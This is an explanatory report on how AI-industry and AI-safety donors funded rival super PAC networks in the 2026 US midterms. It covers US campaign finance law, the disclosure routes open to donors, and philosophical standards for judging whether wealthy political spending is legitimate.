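# Wealthy Donors for AI Regulation: Democratic Counterweight or Plutocratic Influence?

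## How AI money entered American elections

Before the 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of the US Congress, people with large financial stakes in artificial intelligence paid for two opposing campaigns over how to regulate it. Founders and investors backed candidates who favour light national rules, while an AI company and some AI employees paid to elect candidates who want stricter ones. Both camps presented their spending as a defence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its donation by warning that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Its opponents said their mission was to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, along with "those who support that agenda".

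A rich donor who spends money to support AI regulation may have a better democratic claim than one who spends to oppose it, or may just be using wealth to influence politics for a different cause. In this report, safety donors are people and organisations whose political money supports stricter rules for advanced AI, mainly because they fear catastrophic harm. Industry donors are executives, investors and companies whose political money supports light or uniform national rules. The labels refer to what the money supports, so safety donors include some people who work at AI companies.

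Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is the largest network on the industry donors' side. It is a group of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The Public First network spends on behalf of the safety donors. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. The network also has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First. In April 2026 Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

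### What the courts allow

American campaign finance law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending money on one's own messages about a candidate. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had capped each at $1,000, and the Court upheld the cap on contributions but struck down the cap on independent spending.

*Buckley v. Valeo*, a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws, sets out the justices' reasoning. They held that a limit on political spending is a limit on speech, because almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money, and that only an overriding public interest can justify it. They found such an interest in limiting gifts to candidates, because a candidate who depends on a large gift may repay it with favours. Independent spending worried them less, because money is harder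 to trade for a promise when the spender and the candidate have arranged nothing beforehand. The Court also upheld compulsory disclosure, on the grounds that it helps voters judge candidates, deters corruption and makes violations easier to detect.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the freedom to spend to corporations. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free, on demand, shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from funding such messages. To strike down that ban, the Court had to overrule *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce*, in which the justices had accepted that government may guard against "the corrosive and distorting effects of immense aggregations of wealth". According to the FEC's summary, the Court held in 2010 that all speakers draw on money from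 the economic marketplace and that a speaker's wealth is no reason to limit political speech. Corporate gifts to candidates remained illegal, and eight of the nine justices upheld the duty to disclose. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains the disclosure ruling in plain language.

Two months later, a lower court ruling made super PACs possible. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. The court therefore removed the cap on those contributions, though the FEC notes that it still required such groups to register and report.

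On 30 June, in the middle of the 2026 campaign, the Supreme Court went further and struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court restated that government may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (contributions in exchange for official acts) or its appearance. Government may not restrict it merely to prevent a donor's "undue influence" over an officeholder.

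On this view of the law, the two AI networks are treated the same, because the courts do not consider whether a spender is rich, speaks for many people or has a good cause. Those who think one network's money is more legitimate than the other's have to argue from standards that judges have set aside.

### One million dollars, by each route

Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on AI policy in a federal election year.

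The oldest route is hard money, a direct gift to a candidate's campaign. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* sets the limit for an individual at $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), so one person can give a candidate $7,000. The donor would need 143 candidates to use up the million. National party committees can accept more, at $44,300 each per year plus larger sums for special accounts. Campaigns must file regular reports and list everyone who gives more than $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, and candidates must report large late gifts within 48 hours. Voters can usually look up the donor, the amount and the recipient before election day.

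A super PAC can take the whole million in one cheque, but it too must name the donor in a quarterly or monthly report. It has to disclose its advertising sooner than its funding. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* and the matching rules for committees, a group that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report the spending within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the election, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Those notices identify the candidate whom the advertisement helps or attacks. The donor's name doesn't have to appear until the next regular report, which comes about a month after the vote if the cheque arrives in the last three weeks before the general election.

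The third route is a 501(c)(4), an advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires these groups to work primarily for "social welfare". Lobbying for legislation counts towards that purpose and can be a group's only activity. Supporting or opposing candidates does not count, but a group may do it as long as it is not the primary activity. It is unclear how much is allowed, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that even how to measure campaign activity is unsettled.

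What the public finds out about the million then depends on how the nonprofit uses it:

- If the group spends it on lobbying or on general education about AI, it need not name the donor publicly at all. An exception covers broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election. A group that spends more than $10,000 on these in a year must file a statement with the names of certain contributors.
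- If the group itself buys advertisements that urge a vote for or against someone, it must report them on the same 48-hour and 24-hour clock as a super PAC. Since the appeals court's 2020 ruling in *CREW v. FEC*, it must also name every donor who gave more than $200 to influence elections, as the FEC explains. Groups responded by leaving such advertisements to others. The law firm Whiteford observed in *DC Court of Appeals Affirms District Court Decision* that almost all nonprofits concerned about donor confidentiality had avoided them since 2018, when a lower court first ruled the same way.
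- If the group passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the source. The person behind the nonprofit can stay out of sight, before the election and after it.

Reporters and campaigners call election spending dark money when the original donor is not publicly named. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), and voters know about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic chose to announce it.

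Companies that sell to the federal government, as several AI developers do, may not give to candidates, parties or political committees. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024) confirms that the ban extends to super PACs and to the contractor's own independent spending. The ban starts when negotiations begin or the agency asks for proposals, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations end. It also covers payments "to any person for any political purpose", so a contractor cannot avoid it by paying a nonprofit to do its electioneering.

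The ban has large gaps, however. Officers, employees and stockholders of a contractor may give from their personal assets, so a company's president can give the $1 million that the company cannot. The ban also does not cover state and local elections. Because the AI industry's founders hold billions in shares, the ban may have more effect on who gives than on the total given.

The FEC could not enforce these rules for most of the campaign. It needs four commissioners to act, but it lost that quorum in spring 2025 and had only two commissioners from October. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted 19 months without a quorum and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff still published donor reports and flagged apparent errors. The law stayed in force,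 the Congressional Research Service notes, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. But the commission could not approve a civil enforcement action against either network or issue a formal opinion on a doubtful arrangement. On 7 December 2026, the Senate was preparing to vote on two nominees who would restore the quorum.

### What the two sides disagree about

Most of the policy dispute concerns preemption, Congress's power to override state laws with a federal one. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, and states have acted first. Industry donors see the state laws as a growing set of conflicting rules. When Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored his state's AI safety law, ran for Congress, an early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. Safety donors consider the state laws the only binding rules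 in place and do not want Congress to override them without an adequate replacement.

Two of those laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, recur in the argument. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments news site The Paypers, sets out their main terms. The New York law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, a document on how they manage the dangers of their most capable models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California also requires published frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

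These are mostly transparency duties, which require a company to publish its plans and disclose its accidents but largely let it decide whether to release a model. A testing duty would limit that choice by requiring the company to show first that the model had passed certain checks. Carson leans toward such a duty. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), he argued of the newest models that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern".

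Even so, CNBC found that the networks disagree less than the labels "pro" and "anti" regulation suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want protections for children online. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposes state laws as such and pointed out that it supports the RAISE Act. Carson does not reject preemption. He said that if Washington produces a comprehensive federal approach, "then preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

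The history of the RAISE Act shows how ambiguous these statements are. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties and bring it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supports that final version, yet it spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger one. The network may sincerely want rules at about California's level and no stricter, or it may have accepted a law it could no longer stop. The record fits either explanation. In both cases, the law's existence was no longer in doubt, and the two networks were fighting over how strict it should be.

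Both networks can imagine a federal law that overrides the states, but they disagree about what it must contain and what states may do in the meantime. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal programmes into statute, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, saw "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which is close to Carson's condition.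 After the midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard possible, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

If the networks' stated positions differ this little, the size of their spending needs explaining. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Michigan Public that such spending helps decide "who is at the table" when Congress drafts a law. Drafting is when lawmakers settle the kind of details still open here, such as reporting deadlines, penalties and the length of a preemption period. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, also saw commercial rivalry behind the spending, since the antagonism between the networks mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. White doubted that one junior member of Congress would have much effect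 on AI law, and thought the larger purpose was to send a message to everyone else thinking of running on the issue. Whichever side won, White said, would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

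## Standards for judging political spending by the wealthy

Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have proposed several standards for political spending that the courts do not apply. Some of these standards require neither AI donor network to justify its spending, while others require both to do so, whatever their cause. The idea of countervailing power can favour one side, but it has conditions that rich donors may struggle to meet.

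### Free speech and political equality

Defenders of unrestricted political spending argue that voters still decide elections and can weigh an advertisement or ignore it. If government could cap spending because a speaker had too much influence, officials would be deciding how much criticism of themselves to allow. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Buckley*, when it refused to let government restrict some speakers to raise the relative voice of others. Wealth is also only one advantage among many, since a film star or a newspaper owner can reach more voters than most millionaires can. On this view, OpenAI's president and Anthropic are exercising the same right, and neither needs the other's spending to justify their own. Critics could fairly object to a misleading advertisement, but not to the amount spent on it.

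The main rival view rests on political equality, the principle that citizens should have roughly equal opportunity to influence collective decisions, whatever their wealth. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this principle in a 1996 essay, "The Curse of American Politics". He argued that citizens in a democracy judge political contests when they vote, and take part in them when they campaign, organise and try to persuade each other. Unlimited spending may leave citizens equal as judges, since each still has one vote, but not as participants, because a person with $1 million to spare can command the attention of a whole district and a bus driver cannot. This objection applies whatever cause the donor supports.

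In *Money in Politics* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguished several ways money affects a political system. It can buy a politician's vote. It can act as a gatekeeper, since a candidate without donors may be unable to run. It can shape what the public and legislators believe. Owners of capital also have power without giving anything, because governments worry that they will take their investments elsewhere. American courts concern themselves with the bought vote, but political equality is a much broader standard that also covers gatekeeping, which requires no bargain. Molly White raised a concern about gatekeeping when she suggested that the AI networks were sending a message to people who might run for office in future.

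Political giving in the United States is very unequal. Ten people accounted for 7% of political spending in 2018, according to the Prindle Institute, a university ethics centre. In the 2020 election cycle, about 1% of the population gave three-quarters of all political contributions, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in *Constructing Countervailing Power* (Andrias and Sachs, 2021).

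People who believe in political equality would like to cap spending on both sides, but American courts have ruled that out. They must therefore decide how to act under rules they consider unfair. They can consistently believe that nobody should be able to spend $10 million on a congressional race and that, once one side has done so, the other does no further wrong by spending in response. That response may not make citizens any more equal.

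### Countervailing power

Countervailing power is the power that one side of a contest builds to check the power the other side already holds. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term in *American Capitalism* (1952). When he reprinted the chapter in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

Economists had long assumed that competitors keep a powerful company in check, because a mill that overcharges loses its customers to another mill. Galbraith thought this restraint had weakened in industries with only a few giant firms, while a different one had developed among their workers and customers. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked 12-hour days and 72-hour weeks. They could not easily move or go without work, so they eventually organised. Galbraith attributed their union to the steel industry's own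 power, which gave workers a reason to organise and profits worth bargaining over.

Under this theory, the check on power comes from "those who are subject to" it. A rival seller does not qualify, because its opposition is ordinary competition. This matters for AI because some of the money for regulation comes from a company that sells the same kind of product as its opponents. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe has some claim to be subject to the industry's power, but so does everyone else.

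Galbraith accepted that the wealthy could act as proxies for the public. American shoppers never organised against the big food manufacturers. Chain stores bargained prices down instead, and Galbraith thought they did so about as efficiently as a consumers' cooperative would. Even an ungenerous chain had reason to pass on the savings, because anyone with a little capital could open a shop and undercut it. A political donor who acts for the public faces no such pressure to pass on the benefit.

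The proxy also had a drawback. In Scandinavia, consumers formed large cooperatives. Galbraith argued that American consumers did not because chain stores had already filled that role. If the same holds in politics, a rich donor who takes on the AI industry may serve the public but also leave ordinary people with less reason to organise.

Galbraith expected countervailing power to appear only where people had some capacity to organise. Small housebuilders, for example, remained weak against their suppliers. Countervailing power also fails during inflation, when sellers have so many eager buyers that they need not give way to any of them.

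The legal scholars Andrias and Sachs apply the idea of countervailing power to politics and narrow it to mass-membership organisations of people without wealth. Such groups pool small sums, tell officials what ordinary citizens think, monitor government and help members punish politicians who ignore them. They were once much stronger. Andrias and Sachs cite an estimate by the political scientist Theda Skocpol that membership of the large federated associations fell by 60% between 1974 and 1994. Trade unions survive on members' dues, but business outspends them. From 1998 to 2020 the US Chamber of Commerce alone spent $1.62 billion on federal lobbying, against $889 million for all unions combined.

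Sachs and Andrias propose using law to help poor and working-class people organise. A law for tenants, for instance, could let a tenants' union collect dues through the rent, require landlords to negotiate with it and protect rent strikers from eviction. A super PAC with a handful of large donors is very different from such a union, whichever side it takes. But in *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing* (2024), Sachs and Andrias concede that a movement must already be powerful to win laws that would make it powerful. One could therefore argue that wealthy allies have to act in the meantime.

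### Donors with good intentions

A safety donor might reply that the money is meant to benefit the public, not the donor. Philanthropists have long said the same of their foundations, and several political theorists have examined the claim.

Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), treats a large foundation as an unusual form of power because neither customers nor voters can hold it accountable, as they can a company or an elected official. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even a well-meaning donor can take over decisions that belong to the public, or treat recipients as unable to judge for themselves. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Theodore Lechterman objects that large gifts let a few people set public priorities that citizens should decide together.

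Part of this critique concerns the tax relief on charitable gifts, which donors to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s do not receive. Its complaint about accountability applies fully to these donors.

Reich also defends foundations because they can pay for long, risky experiments that companies neglect as unprofitable and politicians neglect because the results will arrive after the next election. Research on rare but catastrophic AI failures fits that description well. However, he assumes that the public will later decide, through government, whether to adopt what the experiments discover, and money that helps choose the government influences that decision before it is made.

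Some evidence suggests that large donors influence the groups they fund. Andrias and Sachs review studies of social movements and find that donors tend to prefer funding lawsuits and policy campaigns to funding member recruitment or protests. Groups that organise the poor receive less than groups whose concerns appeal to richer people. One of their examples is the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued that the Garland Fund, a major donor, moved the NAACP's agenda from racial violence and labour rights towards education, with both good and bad results.

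The evidence for outright control is weaker. Leaders of centres for low-paid workers told researchers that foundations had not dictated their agenda, though foundations could affect its priorities. The risk is also lower when the donor is itself a membership body, as when churches support groups of homeless people. Changing a group's legal form helps less. Some activist groups have moved from charitable status to 501(c)(4) status so that they can do more political work, but Andrias and Sachs expect elites to keep providing much of their money.

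### Whose preferences government follows

These arguments would matter less if government did what most people wanted anyway. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined whether it does, using 1,779 national survey questions from between 1981 and 2002 about whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

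They also needed a measure of pressure from interest groups. For each policy they counted the powerful groups and industries on either side, giving half weight to those with only a mild opinion:

net alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ × somewhat against + 1)

The logarithm (ln) gives each extra group less effect than the one before, on the assumption that going from one supporter to two matters more than going from ten to eleven.

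Taken separately, the views of average citizens, the views of the affluent and the stance of interest groups each predicted what government did. In a model with all three, the estimated effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. A change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% whether few or many average citizens were in favour.

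Gilens and Page were more careful than the journalists who reported this as proof that the rich rule. Their three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Average citizens often got what they wanted because affluent people wanted it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence". Their results also complicate the case for membership organisations. Taken together, the positions of mass-based groups correlated only weakly with the views of average citizens (0.12). Unions tended to side with the average citizen, while gun owners' groups tended not to. Business groups' positions had a slight negative correlation with average citizens' views (−0.10).

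Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 (89.6%). On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference small enough to be chance. The rich did somewhat better at changing policy. Government adopted 37% of the changes favoured by the rich but not the middle class, and 26% of those favoured by the middle class but not the rich. Poor people did worse, as policies with majority support only among the poor passed about 19% of the time, less often than policies without majority support in any group.

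Branham and colleagues point out that democratic theory does not predict a near-even split between the rich and the middle, even though such a split sounds fair. If politicians compete for the voter in the middle, the middle should usually win.

Other critics questioned the statistics. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the 2014 test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where rich and middle-income citizens differed, policy ended up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle.

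Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, challenged Gilens's earlier work with the same data. Gilens had looked only at policies on which rich and poor support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Policies more popular with the affluent passed more often than policies more popular with the poor, but they also tended to have less support among the poor. Pooling the two sets can therefore hide a real tendency, within each set, for policies to pass more often as support among the poor rises, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Enns concluded that the data can't show that government ignores ordinary people, but they also can't show that it treats income groups equally.

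The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes the politics in Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*, a published exchange with Enns. He noted that rich backers had failed to make Andrew Cuomo mayor of New York, but still found it hard to believe that influence does not rise steeply towards the very top. Enns agreed that the super-rich probably have undue influence, but thinks this data set cannot test it. The 90th percentile in these studies is about $146,000 a year in household income, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. Neither the original finding nor the replies measure the influence of people who can donate $1 million.

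The studies therefore leave the central question about the AI networks open. They do not show that large donors usually defeat the public, or that the two usually agree. Polls on a specific subject can show whether a particular donor's aims match public opinion. Even if they match, a result produced by the donor's money rather than the public's view would be democracy by coincidence.

### Two donors, ten units each

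Suppose a candidate for Congress wants strict AI rules, and a donor who dislikes those rules spends 10 units on advertisements against her. Nobody else spends anything until a wealthy rival donor acts as a counterweight by spending 10 units for her.

The reply has some value because voters now hear two cases instead of one. It also weakens the threat to other politicians. Without a rival donor, anyone who takes the same position can expect to face 10 units of unanswered hostile spending. If politicians expect the rival to match that spending four times out of five, the average gap falls to 2 units, and some who would have kept quiet may speak up.

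The donors still chose this race and made AI its subject, and citizens without wealth still spend nothing. If those citizens had raised 5 units to talk about rents and schools, the rival donor's money would have cut their share of all spending from a third to a fifth. The candidate also now depends on her supporter. If that supporter withdraws, she will again face 10 units alone, so she has a reason to keep the supporter happy even if nobody asks her for anything.

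The index that Gilens and Page used for interest groups shows how a measure of balance can miss this. If one group strongly favors a policy and another strongly opposes it, the index is ln 2 − ln 2, which is zero. If no groups take a position, it is ln 1 − ln 1, which is also zero. The two cases get the same score, although interest groups are involved only in the first.

Donors also balance each other only on subjects where rich people disagree. Suppose both donors hold shares in AI companies and neither wants those companies taxed heavily. A candidate who proposes such a tax may find no donor to support her. A reader of Gelman's post offered a more general, untested hypothesis that the richest 1% disagree about a great deal, but no policy reaches the agenda unless some faction of them supports it.

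The source of the reply matters too. If 1,000 members of an association each give a hundredth of a unit, they also raise 10 units, and voters hear the same amount from each side. But here people of ordinary means paid for the reply, and they can stop paying if they dislike what the association does with their money.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any large political donor. They leave out whether AI needs stricter rules, because whether a donor is right about the danger doesn't determine whether their influence on an election is legitimate.

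1. Does the money check an existing power? This test comes from Galbraith. It depends on who spent first, how much power the other side already had, and whether the new spender is subject to that power or competing for it.
2. Do voters know where the money came from? Free-speech defenders can accept this test because it helps listeners judge a message. Believers in political equality want it because nobody can contest influence that they cannot see. The name has to be that of the original donor, and it is most useful before election day.
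3. Does the public share the donor's aims? This follows from the majoritarian idea that Gilens and Page set out to test. The best evidence is polling on specific rules, since nearly everyone likes both safety and innovation in general.
4. Does the donor gain privately? Concern about corruption supports this test, as does the finding that business groups' positions lean slightly away from the average citizen's. A company can gain from weak rules, and it can also gain from strict ones that cost its competitors more.
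5. Can anyone hold the donor to account? Andrias and Sachs and the critics of philanthropy supply this one. It looks for people who could change or stop the spending, such as members who elect the leadership or withhold their dues.

The tests can conflict. Countering a power quickly usually takes a few large donations, while an accountable membership organisation may take years to build. If Congress is about to settle AI law, a donor who waits for a mass movement may act too late. The chain-store example illustrates the opposite risk, that a proxy that does the job well can remove the reason for the movement to form.

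Under Galbraith's theory, private gain alone does not disqualify a donor as a counterweight, because the theory relies on self-interest to create countervailing power. His steelworkers wanted higher pay, and his chain stores wanted profit. It is more damaging if the donor would stop spending once their interests diverged from the public's. A lack of self-interest also does not make a donor accountable, since a billionaire who owns no shares in AI and sincerely fears catastrophe may still answer to nobody.

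Disclosure can conflict with protecting unpopular views, because supporters may face retaliation if their names become public. The Supreme Court recognized that danger in 1958 when it ruled that the NAACP did not have to give Alabama its membership list. That precedent is easier to apply to ordinary members than to a company or multimillionaire trying to swing an election.

Judging donors by public support raises different problems. A donor with popular aims seems more democratic than one with unpopular aims, but Dworkin's objection applies to both, since neither shares the power to command attention with anyone else. Strictly requiring majority support would also count against people who spend money to change the public's mind, which is one purpose of political argument.

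How much each test should count depends on the theory behind it. A free-speech defender might keep only the disclosure test. A believer in political equality would care most about accountability and consider it luck if a donor's aims were popular. Someone who follows Galbraith would first ask what power needs checking, and would tolerate much self-interest in whoever checks it. People could therefore agree on every fact about the two AI networks and still disagree about which has the better claim.

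## Leading the Future: the industry campaign that the counterweight answers

Safety donors who call their spending a counterweight usually mean a counterweight to Leading the Future. The strength of that defence depends on how much power the network's money gave the industry donors, how those donors used that power, and whether they were responding to someone else.

### Four donors and two party arms

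At its launch, Leading the Future planned to put $100 million into federal and state politics. Its leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, who had been a digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, they planned to help friendly candidates of either party and oppose politicians they thought were holding the industry back.

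Nearly all the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. That makes $75 million of the $75.5 million the super PAC had reported by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles FEC data. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

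The super PAC passes most of its money to other groups. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares their advertisements. American Mission called Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big praised Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. The Public First network's two partisan arms advertised in much the same way.

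Leading the Future's announced totals were much larger than the donations it reported. Its leaders said the network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC's filing for that period listed $50.3 million, as NOTUS reported. In April 2026 they claimed more than $140 million, while reported donations stood at $75.5 million. The claimed totals cover affiliated groups, including a nonprofit, and may include pledges. The Brockmans had pledged $50 million and gave half of it, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

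By 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported having $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

These differences affect how large a response the safety donors could justify. When Public First pledged $50 million for the midterms, its co-founder Brad Carson described the other side as having $100 million. But Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs entered 2026 with $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Public First's $50 million was also a pledge rather than cash, but it roughly matched what its opponents had in the bank.

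### Meta, Google and the lobbyists

Other AI companies spent separately on state politics. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including legislative seats, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns data centres in Texas, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for 2027. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Meta also funds a super PAC in California and, with Google, backs another focused on the state's legislative races.

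The industry also had influence outside elections. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, by Issue One's count. That is about as much as Leading the Future reported raising that year. By Galbraith's test, one can therefore point to an existing power that needed checking, even without the super PACs. But Anthropic has some of that power too. It spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's $1.02 million.

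### The method taken from Fairshake

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto was its spokesman.

A group that follows this method first builds a reserve so large that any politician can imagine becoming its target. It then spends heavily against a few critics. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of crypto. The group also backs many friendly candidates from both parties, most of whom would have won anyway. These candidates have reason to be grateful, and their victories make the group look hard to beat.

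Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that easy races inflate Fairshake's success rate. Its preferred candidates won 91% of their 2026 races overall, including all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites. They won only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where money was most likely to matter.

The crypto industry got much of what it wanted from Congress after 2024. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* notes that two Democratic senators whom the industry had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, voted for landmark crypto legislation. Their votes don't prove that the money worked, since the industry may have supported the senators because they already agreed with it.

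Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as the opponent to punish, but elsewhere it looked for likely winners to support. In Texas, American Mission focused on Republican primaries for open seats, several in safely Republican districts. It spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February and accounted for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. He won the nomination. The network could also be flexible about policy. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

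The AI super PACs remained cautious into the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

### Did candidates fall silent?

The Fairshake method depends on frightening politicians whom the group never attacks. Bores believed Leading the Future intended this when it named him as a target about a year before the election. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, he told Lapowsky that the main reason to be so open was "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

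Experts disagreed about whether this would work. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers expect the industry to spend again in future elections and so "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, thought the AI groups were just trying "to elect kindred spirits". If Roberts is right, the money may change who sits in Congress but not what other members are willing to say.

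By the summer, reporters found little sign that candidates feared AI super PACs. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won. In Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the network was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores.

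However, politicians silenced by the threat are hard to identify, because a legislator who quietly abandons a bill gives reporters nothing to write about. Bores and Fiefia became known because they resisted. Their cases show that the threat did not work on everyone, but they don't reveal how many others it worked on. A better test would compare what a large number of politicians proposed and said about AI before and after August 2025.

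It is also unclear why the threat faded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, credited the money that safety donors spent in reply, which came to more than $18 million for Bores alone. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". If Claypool is right, the threat might have faded without help from any wealthy donor. The donors' spending and the public opposition came in the same months, so the New York race cannot separate their effects.

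### Known donors, hidden contractors

Leading the Future does fairly well on the most basic part of disclosure, which is showing who paid. Anyone can look up its four main donors and the dates of their gifts. But a voter who sees an advertisement from "Think Big" or "American Mission" would have to trace the money through the parent group, because neither name suggests a connection to AI.

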